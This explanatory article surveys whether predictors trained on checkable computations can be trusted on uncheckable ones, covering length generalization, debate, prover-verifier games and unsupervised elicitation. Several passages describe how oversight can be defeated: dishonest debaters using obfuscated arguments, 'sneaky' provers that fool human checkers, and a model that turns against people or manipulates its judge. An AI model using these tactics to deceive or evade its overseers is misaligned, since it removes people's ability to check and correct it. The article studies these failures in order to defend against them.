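# Can predictors trained on checkable computations be trusted on uncheckable ones?

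## Checkable and uncheckable computations

Researchers can train a neural network to read a computer program as text and predict its output without running it. If the program runs quickly, anyone can check the prediction against the real output, and training depends on such checks. Nobody can do this for a program that would take a thousand years to run, although a reliable prediction would be most useful there. It is an open question in machine learning whether a network that predicts the outputs of quick programs correctly can be trusted on slow ones. The question matters for AI safety because people hope to use AI systems for work whose results they cannot check.

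In an early demonstration, *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) generated short Python programs that run quickly, ran them, and trained a network to predict each program's output from its text. One program sets a variable to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds 1500 and then 7567, and prints the result, 25011. The network received the program one character at a time and had to produce the output one digit at a time. Before training, it had no information that "+" means addition or that 7 follows 6. Zaremba and Sutskever used only programs that can be evaluated in a single left-to-right pass with a fixed amount of memory, because their network could do no more than that.

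Suppose we now give the trained network a program whose loop runs 10^30 times. A machine that completed 10^18 passes every second would need more than thirty thousand years to run it. If each pass only adds 920, one multiplication replaces the whole loop and the answer is easy to compute. But if each pass scrambles the number and nobody knows a formula for the result, there is no known practical way to compute the output. The output is still a definite number, and the network will still print digits that look no different from the digits of 25011.

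The network in this example is a predictor, a trained model that outputs the result of a computation without necessarily carrying it out. A Python interpreter gets 25011 by doing the additions, while the predictor gets it by whatever procedure training has left in its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network. The 25011 that comes from running the program is the ground truth, meaning the right answer obtained independently of the predictor. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) writes each training example of this sort as a triple (π, x, f(x)), where π is the source code, x is an input and f(x) is the ground truth. A computation is checkable if someone can obtain or confirm f(x) with an acceptable amount of time and money, and uncheckable if nobody can. The border between the two moves as hardware and budgets change.

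The training range is the set of lengths and difficulties that occurred in training. Zaremba and Sutskever tested their network on new programs from the same generator as the training programs, whose loops ran at most 16 times when the numbers had four digits. Nye and colleagues tested outside the training range by training models to add numbers of one to eight digits and then giving them sums with nine and ten. A model that stays correct on inputs longer than any in its training range shows length generalization. Going from eight digits to ten is a modest extension, while going from 16 passes of a loop to 10^30 is a far larger one. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), large extensions remain hard to achieve reliably, even with careful tuning.

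Experiments can also use ground truth in ways that are easy to miss. When Zaremba and Sutskever had their network predict the third digit of an answer, they gave it the correct first two digits, regardless of what it had predicted for them. They acknowledged that accuracy would almost surely drop if the network had to produce the whole output on its own. It would have to do so for an uncheckable program, because nobody knows the correct digits.

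### How a transformer works through a problem

Zaremba and Sutskever used a recurrent network, which reads its input in order and keeps a running memory. Most later evidence concerns the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* and which underlies current language models. A transformer takes its input as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Nye and colleagues put spaces between digits so that each digit became its own token, which makes the problem "2 9 + 5 7" five tokens long.

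Tokens exchange information through attention. From each token's vector the network computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query q of one token with the key k_j of every token j that it may draw on, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The token receives the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j w_j v_j. For example, to find the last digit of 29 + 57, a network could put half the weight on the 9 and half on the 7, and the rest of the layer could compute that they add to 6 with a carry of 1.

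The order of the terms in a weighted sum doesn't affect the result. But order matters in arithmetic problems: "2 9 + 5 7" and "9 2 + 7 5" contain the same five tokens, but the answers are 86 and 167. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a positional encoding, a pattern of numbers that depends on the token's position, to each token's vector. This is one reason long inputs can cause trouble, since a network trained on 40-token inputs has not been trained on the encoding for position 200.

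Depth is another constraint. A transformer has a fixed number of layers (the original had six in each of its two halves), so the number of sequential steps it can take before producing a token is the same however hard the problem is. But it writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Nye and colleagues used this to give their models a scratchpad, where they write intermediate steps before the final answer. For 29 + 57, the model copies out the problem with a carry of 0, writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with a carry of 0, and ends with 86. The model sees these steps written out in training, but at test time it gets only the problem and has to write the steps itself. In language models, this technique is called chain of thought. A supervisor can check the steps one by one, but checking 10^30 steps takes as much work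 as running the program.

### Three reasons why an answer may be uncheckable

The looping program is uncheckable because the computation is too long. The 10^100th digit of π is uncheckable for the same reason. Its value is fixed, but no computer can calculate it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the general case in *Learning and logic*, an essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He takes a program f that is simple to define but prohibitively hard to evaluate, and asks for an input y that makes f(x, y) equal 1 for a given x. Even if a candidate y is only a few characters long, nobody can check it, because running f on it would take too much computation.

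Other computations are uncheckable because the supervisor lacks the knowledge to confirm the answer or cannot carry out the search required. For example, if a predictor offers an assignment of values that satisfies a logical formula with 300 true-or-false variables, a computer can confirm it in moments. If the predictor answers that no such assignment exists, confirmation may require a search through some 10^90 possibilities. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of missing knowledge, in which a language model that has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with much that is outdated or debunked, gives medical advice. People without medical training cannot tell whether a given answer rests on sound research or on the outdated or debunked material. A clinician often could, so whether the answer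 is checkable depends on the supervisor. It is uncheckable for everyone only if no expert knows either.

Some questions have no agreed standard of correctness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can see whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define a bus. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement is also systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues place much of scientific research in this group. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it. A predictor trained on their judgements would have learned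 to endorse the aether.

A prediction about a long program is right or wrong whether or not anyone finds out, and everybody agrees on what would settle it, whereas experts may disagree about what would settle a fuzzy question. Experiments on length generalization use crisp tasks such as addition, so they bear on fuzzy tasks only by analogy. Other questions could be settled by trying, but trying would be unsafe. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm to see whether it does. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, labels such tasks "unsafe to verify".

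### What testing can and cannot reach

An unchecked answer is less worrying if we can learn something about it by testing the component that produced it. The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor distinguished three situations by how much such tests let us infer about unchecked answers.

In the most favourable case, people can test the behaviour that matters. Taylor's example is a SAT solver, a program that looks for satisfying assignments to logical formulas. Anyone can score the solver by substituting its assignment into the formula. Another example is a predictor of what a person would answer after thinking briefly about a question, because people can ask that person the question. They don't have to test every answer, as long as any question might be tested, because two predictors that differ noticeably will eventually disagree on a question that somebody asks. Taylor's criterion is that,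 given ten candidate components of which only one is good, people can end up with something about as good, using somewhat more resources. She notes, however, that if the rest of the system does more with the solver's assignment than confirm that it works, two valid assignments may have different effects, and scoring validity does not measure that difference.

Often people can test only behaviour that is analogous to the behaviour that matters. In one of Taylor's cases, it is impractical to let someone think about a question for two weeks, so testers can compare the predictor with real people only over shorter periods, but the system uses its predictions of what a person would conclude after ten weeks. In her other case, people test an engine that predicts numbers defined by logical formulas on numbers they can compute, then use it for numbers they cannot. The program with 10^30 passes is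 another example. Taylor thought good behaviour might carry over from the cases people can test to the analogous ones they cannot, but she shared Christiano's scepticism about relying on a transfer that nobody can observe.

Taylor's last situation lacks even the analogy. The designers of an AI system that is supposed to make paperclips look inside its model of the world for the concept "paperclip". They can test whether a candidate concept predicts what photographs of paperclips look like, but they can't use this test to check whether the system's plans for making paperclips with new technology would produce the right objects. Taylor thought that learning human values has the same problem, because a model can predict very well what people do and still be wrong about what they value.

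How close an analogy has to be is a matter of judgement. A person with ten weeks to think can abandon a whole line of attack and start again, which ten-day tests might never show, even though ten weeks of thought may look like more of what happens in ten days.

### Experiments with withheld answers

Researchers can't score a predictor on computations nobody can check, because nobody has the answers. They instead pick problems whose answers they can obtain and use the harder ones as stand-ins for uncheckable computations. They keep the answers to these harder problems out of training and use them only for scoring.

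For example, in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on problems of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, eight times the largest in training. To discount lucky guesses, they computed a normalized accuracy, (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the share of right answers and b is the share that guessing would get. To pass, a network needed a normalized accuracy above 90% at every test size, which on a yes-or-no task means more than 95% right answers. They tracked performance as the problems grew because a large enough network could succeed at a single size by memorizing a table of answers.

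Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of the 135 networks they trained on it passed. They chose this generous rule because they wanted to know whether transformers can find a general solution at all. The 135 networks covered every combination of three network sizes, nine positional encodings and five seeds, which are the random numbers that fix a network's starting weights. Anyone using such a network on uncheckable problems would have to know which of the 135 to pick, and Altabaa and colleagues could identify one that passed only because they had the answers at size 256.

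The same method can be used with difficulty in place of length. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied easy-to-hard generalization, the ability to stay correct on problems harder than those the training labels covered. In one of their tests, the easy set contained labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and the hard set contained unlabelled solutions to school mathematics problems. They scored the results against ground truth and acknowledged that none would be available for real tasks beyond human ability. They also used labels to choose the layer at which they read the language model's internal activity, picking the one where one of their methods had done best on the unmodified mathematics problems.

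Bowman and colleagues recommend a design called sandwiching, proposed by Ajeya Cotra in 2021, for supervisors who lack knowledge. It requires a model that is more capable than non-experts at some task but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the results at the end. In a first trial, Bowman and colleagues used an existing answer key instead of experts. Participants could consult a language model and had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which was too little time to read it. One of the five participants scored 89% without the model, against 49% for the others. The researchers excluded that person because the design requires people who lack something the model can supply. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software, with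 users who can neither fully specify what they want nor verify what they get.

Failure on withheld answers is measurable and counts directly against a method. Success is harder to interpret, because every withheld answer is one that somebody was able to obtain. Passing at size 256 doesn't show how a network performs at sizes no computer can handle. For capable models, there is a further difficulty. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) used weak models to supervise stronger ones as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman systems, and it discusses two differences that could make present results look better than results in the real case. Today's models may have seen the relevant skills in their training text, whereas superhuman skills may never appear in any text and could be harder to draw out. Future models will also probably be very good at predicting what people think,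 and might then reproduce their supervisors' mistakes.

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) consider using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. No one could score the detector on those cases. Its inadequacy, they write, "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

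## Three views on trusting a predictor beyond what can be checked

If a predictor can fail without anyone noticing, people can respond in three ways. They can decline to rely on it outside the cases they can check. They can rely on it outside those cases if its record on checked cases is good enough. Or they can require the system to support its answers with steps that somebody can check. One person can hold more than one of these views. Christiano, for example, distrusts bare predictors on uncheckable questions and has also helped to develop several methods of the third kind.

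### Do not rely on it

In his Arbital essay, Christiano considers machines that are supposed to discover a fact, such as the mass of the Higgs boson, when nobody can independently check whether they succeeded. He studies logical sentences because they are the simplest case. Their meaning is exact, so the only difficulty is finding out whether they are true. An obvious approach is to train a model on sentences that a computer can settle, so that it gives high probabilities to the true ones, and then ask it about sentences that no computer can settle.

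Christiano objects that the training set can contain only sentences simple enough to evaluate, so the model has had "zero training on sentences that are too-complex-to-evaluate". He adds that once people use the model on complex sentences, they can't tell whether it is generalizing correctly. A wrong probability for an unsettled sentence looks just like a right one, whereas engineers can hear and correct the mistakes a speech recognizer makes on a new accent. Two models could agree on every sentence anyone can settle and disagree on all the others, and neither training scores nor later experience would distinguish them.

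Christiano makes an exception for simple functions such as multiplication, where he finds this kind of generalization plausible. The rule for multiplying is short and stays the same however long the numbers are. Judging whether an arbitrary sentence is true draws on many abilities, and he expects any model that does it well to be complex and messy. He would be "completely unsurprised" if many models that do well on easy sentences behaved pathologically on very hard ones. The exception covers only what a network has the resources to compute, so it doesn't extend to the loop that scrambles a number 10^30 times.

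Another idea is to train on complex sentences, using people's best guesses as labels. Christiano replies that this produces a system that predicts those guesses, including the mistaken ones. For example, a predictor trained on the judgments of nineteenth-century physicists would have labeled the aether as real. Such predictions would not help people control a system that knows more than they do.

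In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike adds a worry about deliberate deception. He expects superhuman models to understand when people are taking a "leap of faith on generalization", which makes that a natural moment for such a model to turn against them. Christiano's objection, by contrast, applies equally to a model with no aims.

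People who won't rely on predictors need other methods, such as programs that search for proofs. These programs give answers people can trust, but when Christiano wrote his essay, they lagged far behind trained models. He thought this was partly because logic is good for stating problems but often terrible for thinking about them. For example, someone who learns several facts about the order of X, Y and Z does better to picture them on a line than to list every inequality. Christiano said he might eventually be convinced that controlling AI has to rest on assumptions about generalization, but he had not yet given up on avoiding them.

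### Rely on it when the evidence is good

The case for relying on a predictor begins with the fact that a good score can rule out memorization. There are about 10^16 ways to pair two numbers of up to eight digits. If a network trains on a million of these pairs and then adds fresh pairs correctly, it must have learned some procedure rather than a table of answers. The familiar procedure, adding column by column and carrying, works for any number of digits. One that matched it up to eight digits and then failed would seem to need an extra part. Whether this is true of real networks is an empirical question, though. A network whose positional encodings are untrained beyond the eighth digit needs no extra part to fail at the ninth.

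One can test this inference on harder cases withheld from training. Suppose a predictor trained on loops of up to 16 passes is still correct at 32, 64 and 128. A shortcut tied to the training lengths would probably have caused errors by then. The evidence is strongest for loops of 256 passes and weakens as loops get longer. Getting from 128 passes to 10^30 takes more than 92 doublings.

Another argument, specific to language models, challenges Christiano's premise of zero training. These models learn from an enormous amount of text before anyone trains them on a particular task, so they may already have learned about questions that are beyond the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* argues that a model able to write complicated code should also be able to judge whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only needs to draw out that ability rather than teach it.

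In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase, Bansal and colleagues proposed the same explanation after finding that easy examples were often nearly as useful as hard ones in preparing a model for hard questions. They concluded that supervising models on hard tasks "may be easier than previously thought". But they warned that the result might not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort produces a reliable label.

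Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and used no outside labels. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels that the model itself finds coherent. It scores a labelled set D by

U(D) = α·M(D) − I(D)

Here M(D) measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, as a sum of log-probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the algorithm could score well by giving every example the same label. The search starts from a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it.

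Wen and colleagues tried this on a task where models far outperform people, judging which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model reached 80% with labels it had generated itself, matching its accuracy with the true labels. The researchers also built a task to defeat the method, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun isn't part of its concept of a good poem. So the method can draw out a concept that is already prominent in the model, but coherence alone doesn't guarantee the concept people wanted. For example, labels based on what most people believe could be just as coherent as labels based on what is true.

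Bowkis and colleagues point out that anyone who takes this approach has to predict how training on an easier task will carry over to the hard one. A good score on the easier task is only part of the evidence for that prediction.

### Make the answer rest on checkable steps

Christiano's own proposal in the Arbital essay, which he calls extremely preliminary, is a game between two models. P, the predictor, assigns probabilities to logical sentences. A, the challenger, looks for places where those probabilities contradict one another. There is also a growing stock of observations, which are sentences known to be true. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", A can make four kinds of challenge:

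1. For any sentences φ and ψ, P(φ) should equal P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).
2. If φ is a general statement about x, adding one of its instances should change nothing, so P(φ ∧ φ[x := t]) = P(φ). For example, "x + 0 = x" already covers "7 + 0 = 7".
3. If φ and ψ are obviously equivalent, P(φ) should equal P(ψ).
4. If φ is an observation, P(φ) should be 1.

Let φ be "the output of this program is even" and ψ be "the output is divisible by 3". Suppose P assigns probabilities of 0.7 to φ, 0.3 to φ ∧ ψ and 0.2 to φ ∧ ¬ψ. An even number either is or isn't divisible by 3, so the last two should add up to 0.7. They add up to 0.5, so A has found a gap of 0.2 even though nobody knows the output. The check doesn't show which of the three numbers is wrong. P could close the gap by lowering the first to 0.5 or by raising the others, but either change might make its predictions less accurate.

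In each round A picks a challenge, and separate copies of P assign a probability to each sentence in it. P's penalty grows with the distance between its probabilities and the nearest consistent set, and A's reward equals that penalty. If A used only the fourth kind of challenge, the game would amount to ordinary training on known answers. The other three penalize P for inconsistency even where no answers are known. A can also lead P through a computation step by step. For example, one program from Zaremba and Sutskever starts at 8584 and adds 920 eight times. P has to accept 9504 after the first addition, 10424 after the second, and so on until only 25011 is consistent as the output. Like checking a scratchpad line by line, this takes at least as much work as running the program unless a shorter argument exists.

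Christiano states that a P with no inconsistencies would correspond to a proper probability distribution over the possibilities that fit the observations. Any real P will always have inconsistencies, A will always find some of them, and training will never finish fixing them. The only assurance is that P is consistent on the kinds of questions A tends to ask. If people care about one particular sentence, A may spend all its time on contradictions unrelated to it.

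This is the relevance problem, and Christiano writes that "without correcting it, the whole thing is useless". He suggests rewarding A for errors on sentences that P considers correlated with the sentence people care about, or training a separate function to score relevance. He sees no principled reason to expect either to work. The first also depends on P's view of which sentences are correlated, and that view may be wrong.

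He also sees a problem with the referee, which accepts only contradictions of these four kinds. People also judge by statistical regularities and rules of thumb, and A can't turn those into a penalty. A human referee could consider them, but a powerful A would then have a reason to manipulate the human.

### Debate and prover-verifier games

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) accepted a human judge and relied on a second AI system to expose manipulation. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test in each setting.

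Debate can greatly reduce how much of a long computation a judge must check. Suppose one agent, Alice, announces the output of the program with 10^30 passes and the value halfway through. If the output is wrong, one of the halves must contain an error, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then gives the value at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. After about 100 rounds they disagree about a single pass, which the judge can run quickly. A judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can use perfectly played debates to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long they take.

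That result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice and Bob have to know the values at the midpoints, and no real system would know them for a loop that scrambles its number. Debate is meant for cases where a model has reached an answer in a way that people can't follow but that the debaters can explain to them.

In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had two agents debate which handwritten digit a picture showed. The judge was a neural network that saw only six of the picture's pixels. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When an honest agent and a lying agent committed to different digits and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. This judge couldn't see the whole picture, but human judges of real arguments have other weaknesses. Irving and colleagues worried that people might simply believe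 whatever they want to hear.

Prover-verifier games train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a large language model, the prover, solves school mathematics problems in one of two roles. It earns reward for convincing solutions, which must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. A smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Ideally, the helpful prover writes only correct solutions and the verifier accepts them all (completeness). The verifier should also reject every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write (soundness).

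As training went on, people working under a time limit judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though the small verifier had stood in for them during training. They also became worse at catching the sneaky solutions. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They used known answers to train both the prover and the verifier. On problems without known answers, their verifier would itself be a predictor trained on checkable cases, so Christiano's original objection would apply to it.

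### Obfuscated arguments and a reply

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model's own computation may be short while the version a person could judge is far too long for the model to write out. The debaters can therefore show the judge only a sample of that version. Whether this is enough depends on an honest debater being able to find the part that contains the mistake.

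Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that often nobody can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the ranges, nearly every claim the judge inspects will be true.

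Barnes and Christiano found that human debaters could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, so learning to distrust this particular form might not be enough to protect a judge. The dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a plausible subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong, and argues that it supports the answer. After many repetitions the argument contains a false step, but neither debater knows where. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so in both cases the judge sees much the same exchange, in which one debater says that an error is unlikely and the other says that there is probably one somewhere.

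Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify only arguments small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believed that no such argument supports many important decisions. Unless researchers find a class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot the flaws, supervising those decisions would require trusting what models have learned from their training data, the reliance on generalization that Christiano had hoped to avoid.

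One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols of this type in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always succeed, but the debaters can no longer skip the parts they agree on. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets them skip those parts again by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward in proportion to his error. Human judgement settles the final round.

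Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 0.1, and if she hides the flaw in the same way again, his next error is at most 0.01. She therefore gains almost nothing by obfuscating. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her gain this small, on average over questions, with computing effort comparable to hers.

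However, an honest Alice wins reliably only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that a majority do has a ρ of 4, and a few bad studies can't overturn it. The protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in July 2026.

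The program with 10^30 passes shows how restrictive this can be. If debaters repeatedly split it in half, there are about 100 levels of splitting, and ρ is 2 because a claim about any stretch holds only if the claims about both halves hold. According to the theorem, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ raised to the number of levels, which here is 2^100, or about 10^30. That is about as many debates as the program has passes, so the guarantee offers no advantage over running the program. Scientific questions that rest on many pieces of evidence look more promising, but only if the pieces are independent. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing protocols can handle evidence whose errors are correlated. Ten studies that share a mistaken assumption provide much weaker evidence than ten independent ones, and a judge who misses the connection will be overconfident.

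### Where the views part

People who hold these views disagree about facts, and may also differ over how much risk to accept. If networks with perfect scores on checked cases have usually learned the general procedure, Christiano's exception for multiplication covers much more than he assumed. If they have often learned shortcuts, a good score is weak evidence of accuracy on longer inputs, and it matters whether better positional encodings or written-out steps eliminate the failures or only move them to even longer inputs. Researchers can measure how quickly today's language models lose accuracy as a computation gets longer. It may also be possible to work out mathematically how many checked cases are needed to justify trusting a prediction on an unchecked one.

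Other disagreements concern what a model knows and what it reveals. The argument from hidden knowledge works only if capable models already represent the answers to hard questions, and if training on easy questions brings out those answers rather than what a supervisor would say. Christiano's argument assumes that nobody can tell when a predictor has gone wrong, so it would be much weaker if people could detect signs of failure without knowing the right answer. Debate depends on how many of the decisions people care about have stable arguments behind them, which is still an open question. Barnes and Christiano thought that many do not, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that a proof checker can handle mathematical claims and that most of the rest will turn out to be stable.

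## Does a perfect score on checked cases show that the algorithm was learned?

If Christiano is right to make an exception for multiplication, a network that multiplies short numbers perfectly has probably learned the general rule. Since 2014, researchers have trained networks on arithmetic, sorting and similar tasks and then looked for inputs on which the networks fail. Many networks with perfect or nearly perfect scores had learned a procedure that works only on inputs like those in training. Others, trained in the same way from different starting weights, stayed correct on inputs far beyond those in training.

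### Networks that learned to add

Zaremba and Sutskever varied the difficulty of their programs by changing length (the number of digits in each integer) and nesting (the number of operations combined in one program). Accuracy fell as either increased. They also trained networks to add two numbers with the same number of digits, and reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit numbers. This is the share of characters predicted correctly when the network is given the correct earlier digits. If one character in a hundred is wrong and the errors are independent, about one sum in ten contains a mistake.

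Several procedures other than addition could earn such a score. Zaremba and Sutskever pointed out that a network could add each column and ignore the carries, which gives the right answer whenever no column adds up to more than 9. It could also memorize all sums of two-digit numbers and handle long numbers in two-digit blocks. They did not know how far their network relied on memorization, because their test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems.

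One of their printed examples suggests that the networks may not have learned to carry correctly. Four networks, each trained on a different schedule of easy and hard examples, were given 8 × 786463, which is 6291704. All four got the first two digits and the last digit right but made at least two mistakes in between. The first two digits follow from the rough size of the numbers, and the last follows from 8 × 3 = 24, but the middle digits depend on the carries.

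A year later, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, reported much better results. Their Neural GPU applies the same few operations to its whole input once for every input symbol, so it takes more steps on longer inputs. They trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and counted an answer as correct only if every bit was right. The best networks made no errors in addition or multiplication on any number they tested, up to 2,000 bits. A recurrent network with attention, trained with the same techniques, got 73% of additions right at 25 bits and none at 100. For each task, they trained 729 Neural GPUs with different settings and seeds. Many worked at 200 bits, but usually only a few worked at 2,000.

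Neural GPUs, a type of neural network, can fail on simple inputs even after an error-free record at 100 times the training length, which would persuade many people to rely on a predictor. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) describes networks that got more than 99% of random additions right at lengths far beyond training but failed on sums that carry a digit through many columns, such as 99,999,999,999 + 1.

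Random tests almost never include sums with long carries. In binary, a carry passes through a column only if that column holds one 0 and one 1, which happens half the time. A carry therefore passes through k columns with probability 2^-k, or about one in a million for 20 columns. Most of the binary networks failed on carries longer than that. In decimal, the two digits in a column must add up to 9, so the probability is 10^-k. Most decimal networks became unreliable after six digits, where the probability is also about one in a million. The networks could carry about as far as random training examples had required. Adding long carries to the training data helped only up to the length of the training numbers. Networks trained on 20-digit numbers usually handled 20 carries but not 30.

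A network that multiplied random 100-digit numbers with under 1% error, and got 2 × 2 right, could still get 2 × 2 wrong when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits written this way. Networks trained from different random seeds failed on different pairs, so averaging their outputs removes this problem. Averaging doesn't help with long carries, because all the networks failed on them.

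These results weaken the argument that doubling or quadrupling the input length would expose a shortcut. A network can be right on nearly all random 100-digit sums and wrong on a 30-digit sum with a long carry. Testers therefore need long inputs that are also hard, which requires knowing what makes an input hard. Testers know that long carries make addition hard, but perhaps nobody knows which inputs are hard for a program that scrambles a number in an unfamiliar way.

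Price and colleagues also trained 1,121 copies of a network for decimal addition, changing only the seed, and measured how many carries it took before each copy was wrong half the time. The number was between 7 and 9 for 94% of the copies and at least 33 for another 5.5%, with a maximum of 112. Almost none fell between the two groups. If all the copies had learned one procedure with varying precision, we would expect a single cluster, so the gap suggests at least two procedures. By a rough extrapolation, finding a network that handles 1,000 carries would take 200 million attempts.

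Better design can reduce this dependence on luck. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) changed the network so that every trained copy handled inputs 100 times longer than those in training, with less than 1% error. This doesn't show that the copies had learned the general algorithm, because the networks that failed on long carries also had error rates below 1% on random inputs.

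### Two ways to sort a list

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, October 2026) traced differences between seeds to different algorithms inside the networks. The study trained small transformers to sort. The network receives 16 different whole numbers in random order and writes them out from smallest to largest. At each step, it has to find the next larger number in the input.

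The transformers had two layers, although one is enough in principle, and no positional encodings. They trained on new random lists at each of 60,000 updates, so they could not succeed by memorizing lists. All the networks in the comparison sorted lists of 16 perfectly. The researchers kept training after that point until the loss, a measure of how much probability a network gives to wrong outputs, was close to zero. The networks trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

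To see how each network worked, Gatmiry and colleagues switched off only its second attention layer. Some networks, which they call single-stage, still sorted every list correctly. The rest, which they call two-stage, got almost no lists right. Every network needed its first attention layer.

The two groups of networks had indistinguishable scores at length 16, but they differed when tested on lists of other lengths, up to the longest possible. The two-stage networks remained almost perfect, while the single-stage networks made more and more errors as the lists grew.

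The single-stage networks also failed on some lists of the training length. If the input consisted of consecutive integers in shuffled order, such as the numbers from 101 to 116, they could not sort it, but two-stage networks could. Random lists of 16 numbers hardly ever look like this. When K different numbers come from the range 1 to N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

(N + 1)/(K + 1)

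With 512 possible values, the average gap between neighbours is about 30 in a list of 16 numbers and about 2 in a list of 256. In a list of all 512 values, every gap is 1. Close neighbours are rare in short lists but unavoidable in long ones, so the weakness that hardly affected the score at length 16 caused the failure at greater lengths.

Training on longer lists helped with small gaps but made large gaps harder to handle. With 256 possible values, single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 placed 89% of the numbers correctly when the list was consecutive, making about three mistakes per list. Those trained on lists of 64 made no mistakes. But large gaps are rare in long lists, and the largest gap a network could handle shrank as the training lists got longer.

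The researchers examined attention weights to find out why the two groups differ. In a single-stage network, attention falls mostly on the correct next number but also on somewhat larger ones, so the later parts of the network have to pick the right number from a mixture. At the training length, an average of 3.6 input numbers received a weight above 0.04. On lists eight times as long, the average rose to 8.7, compared with 3.1 in the first attention layer of two-stage networks.

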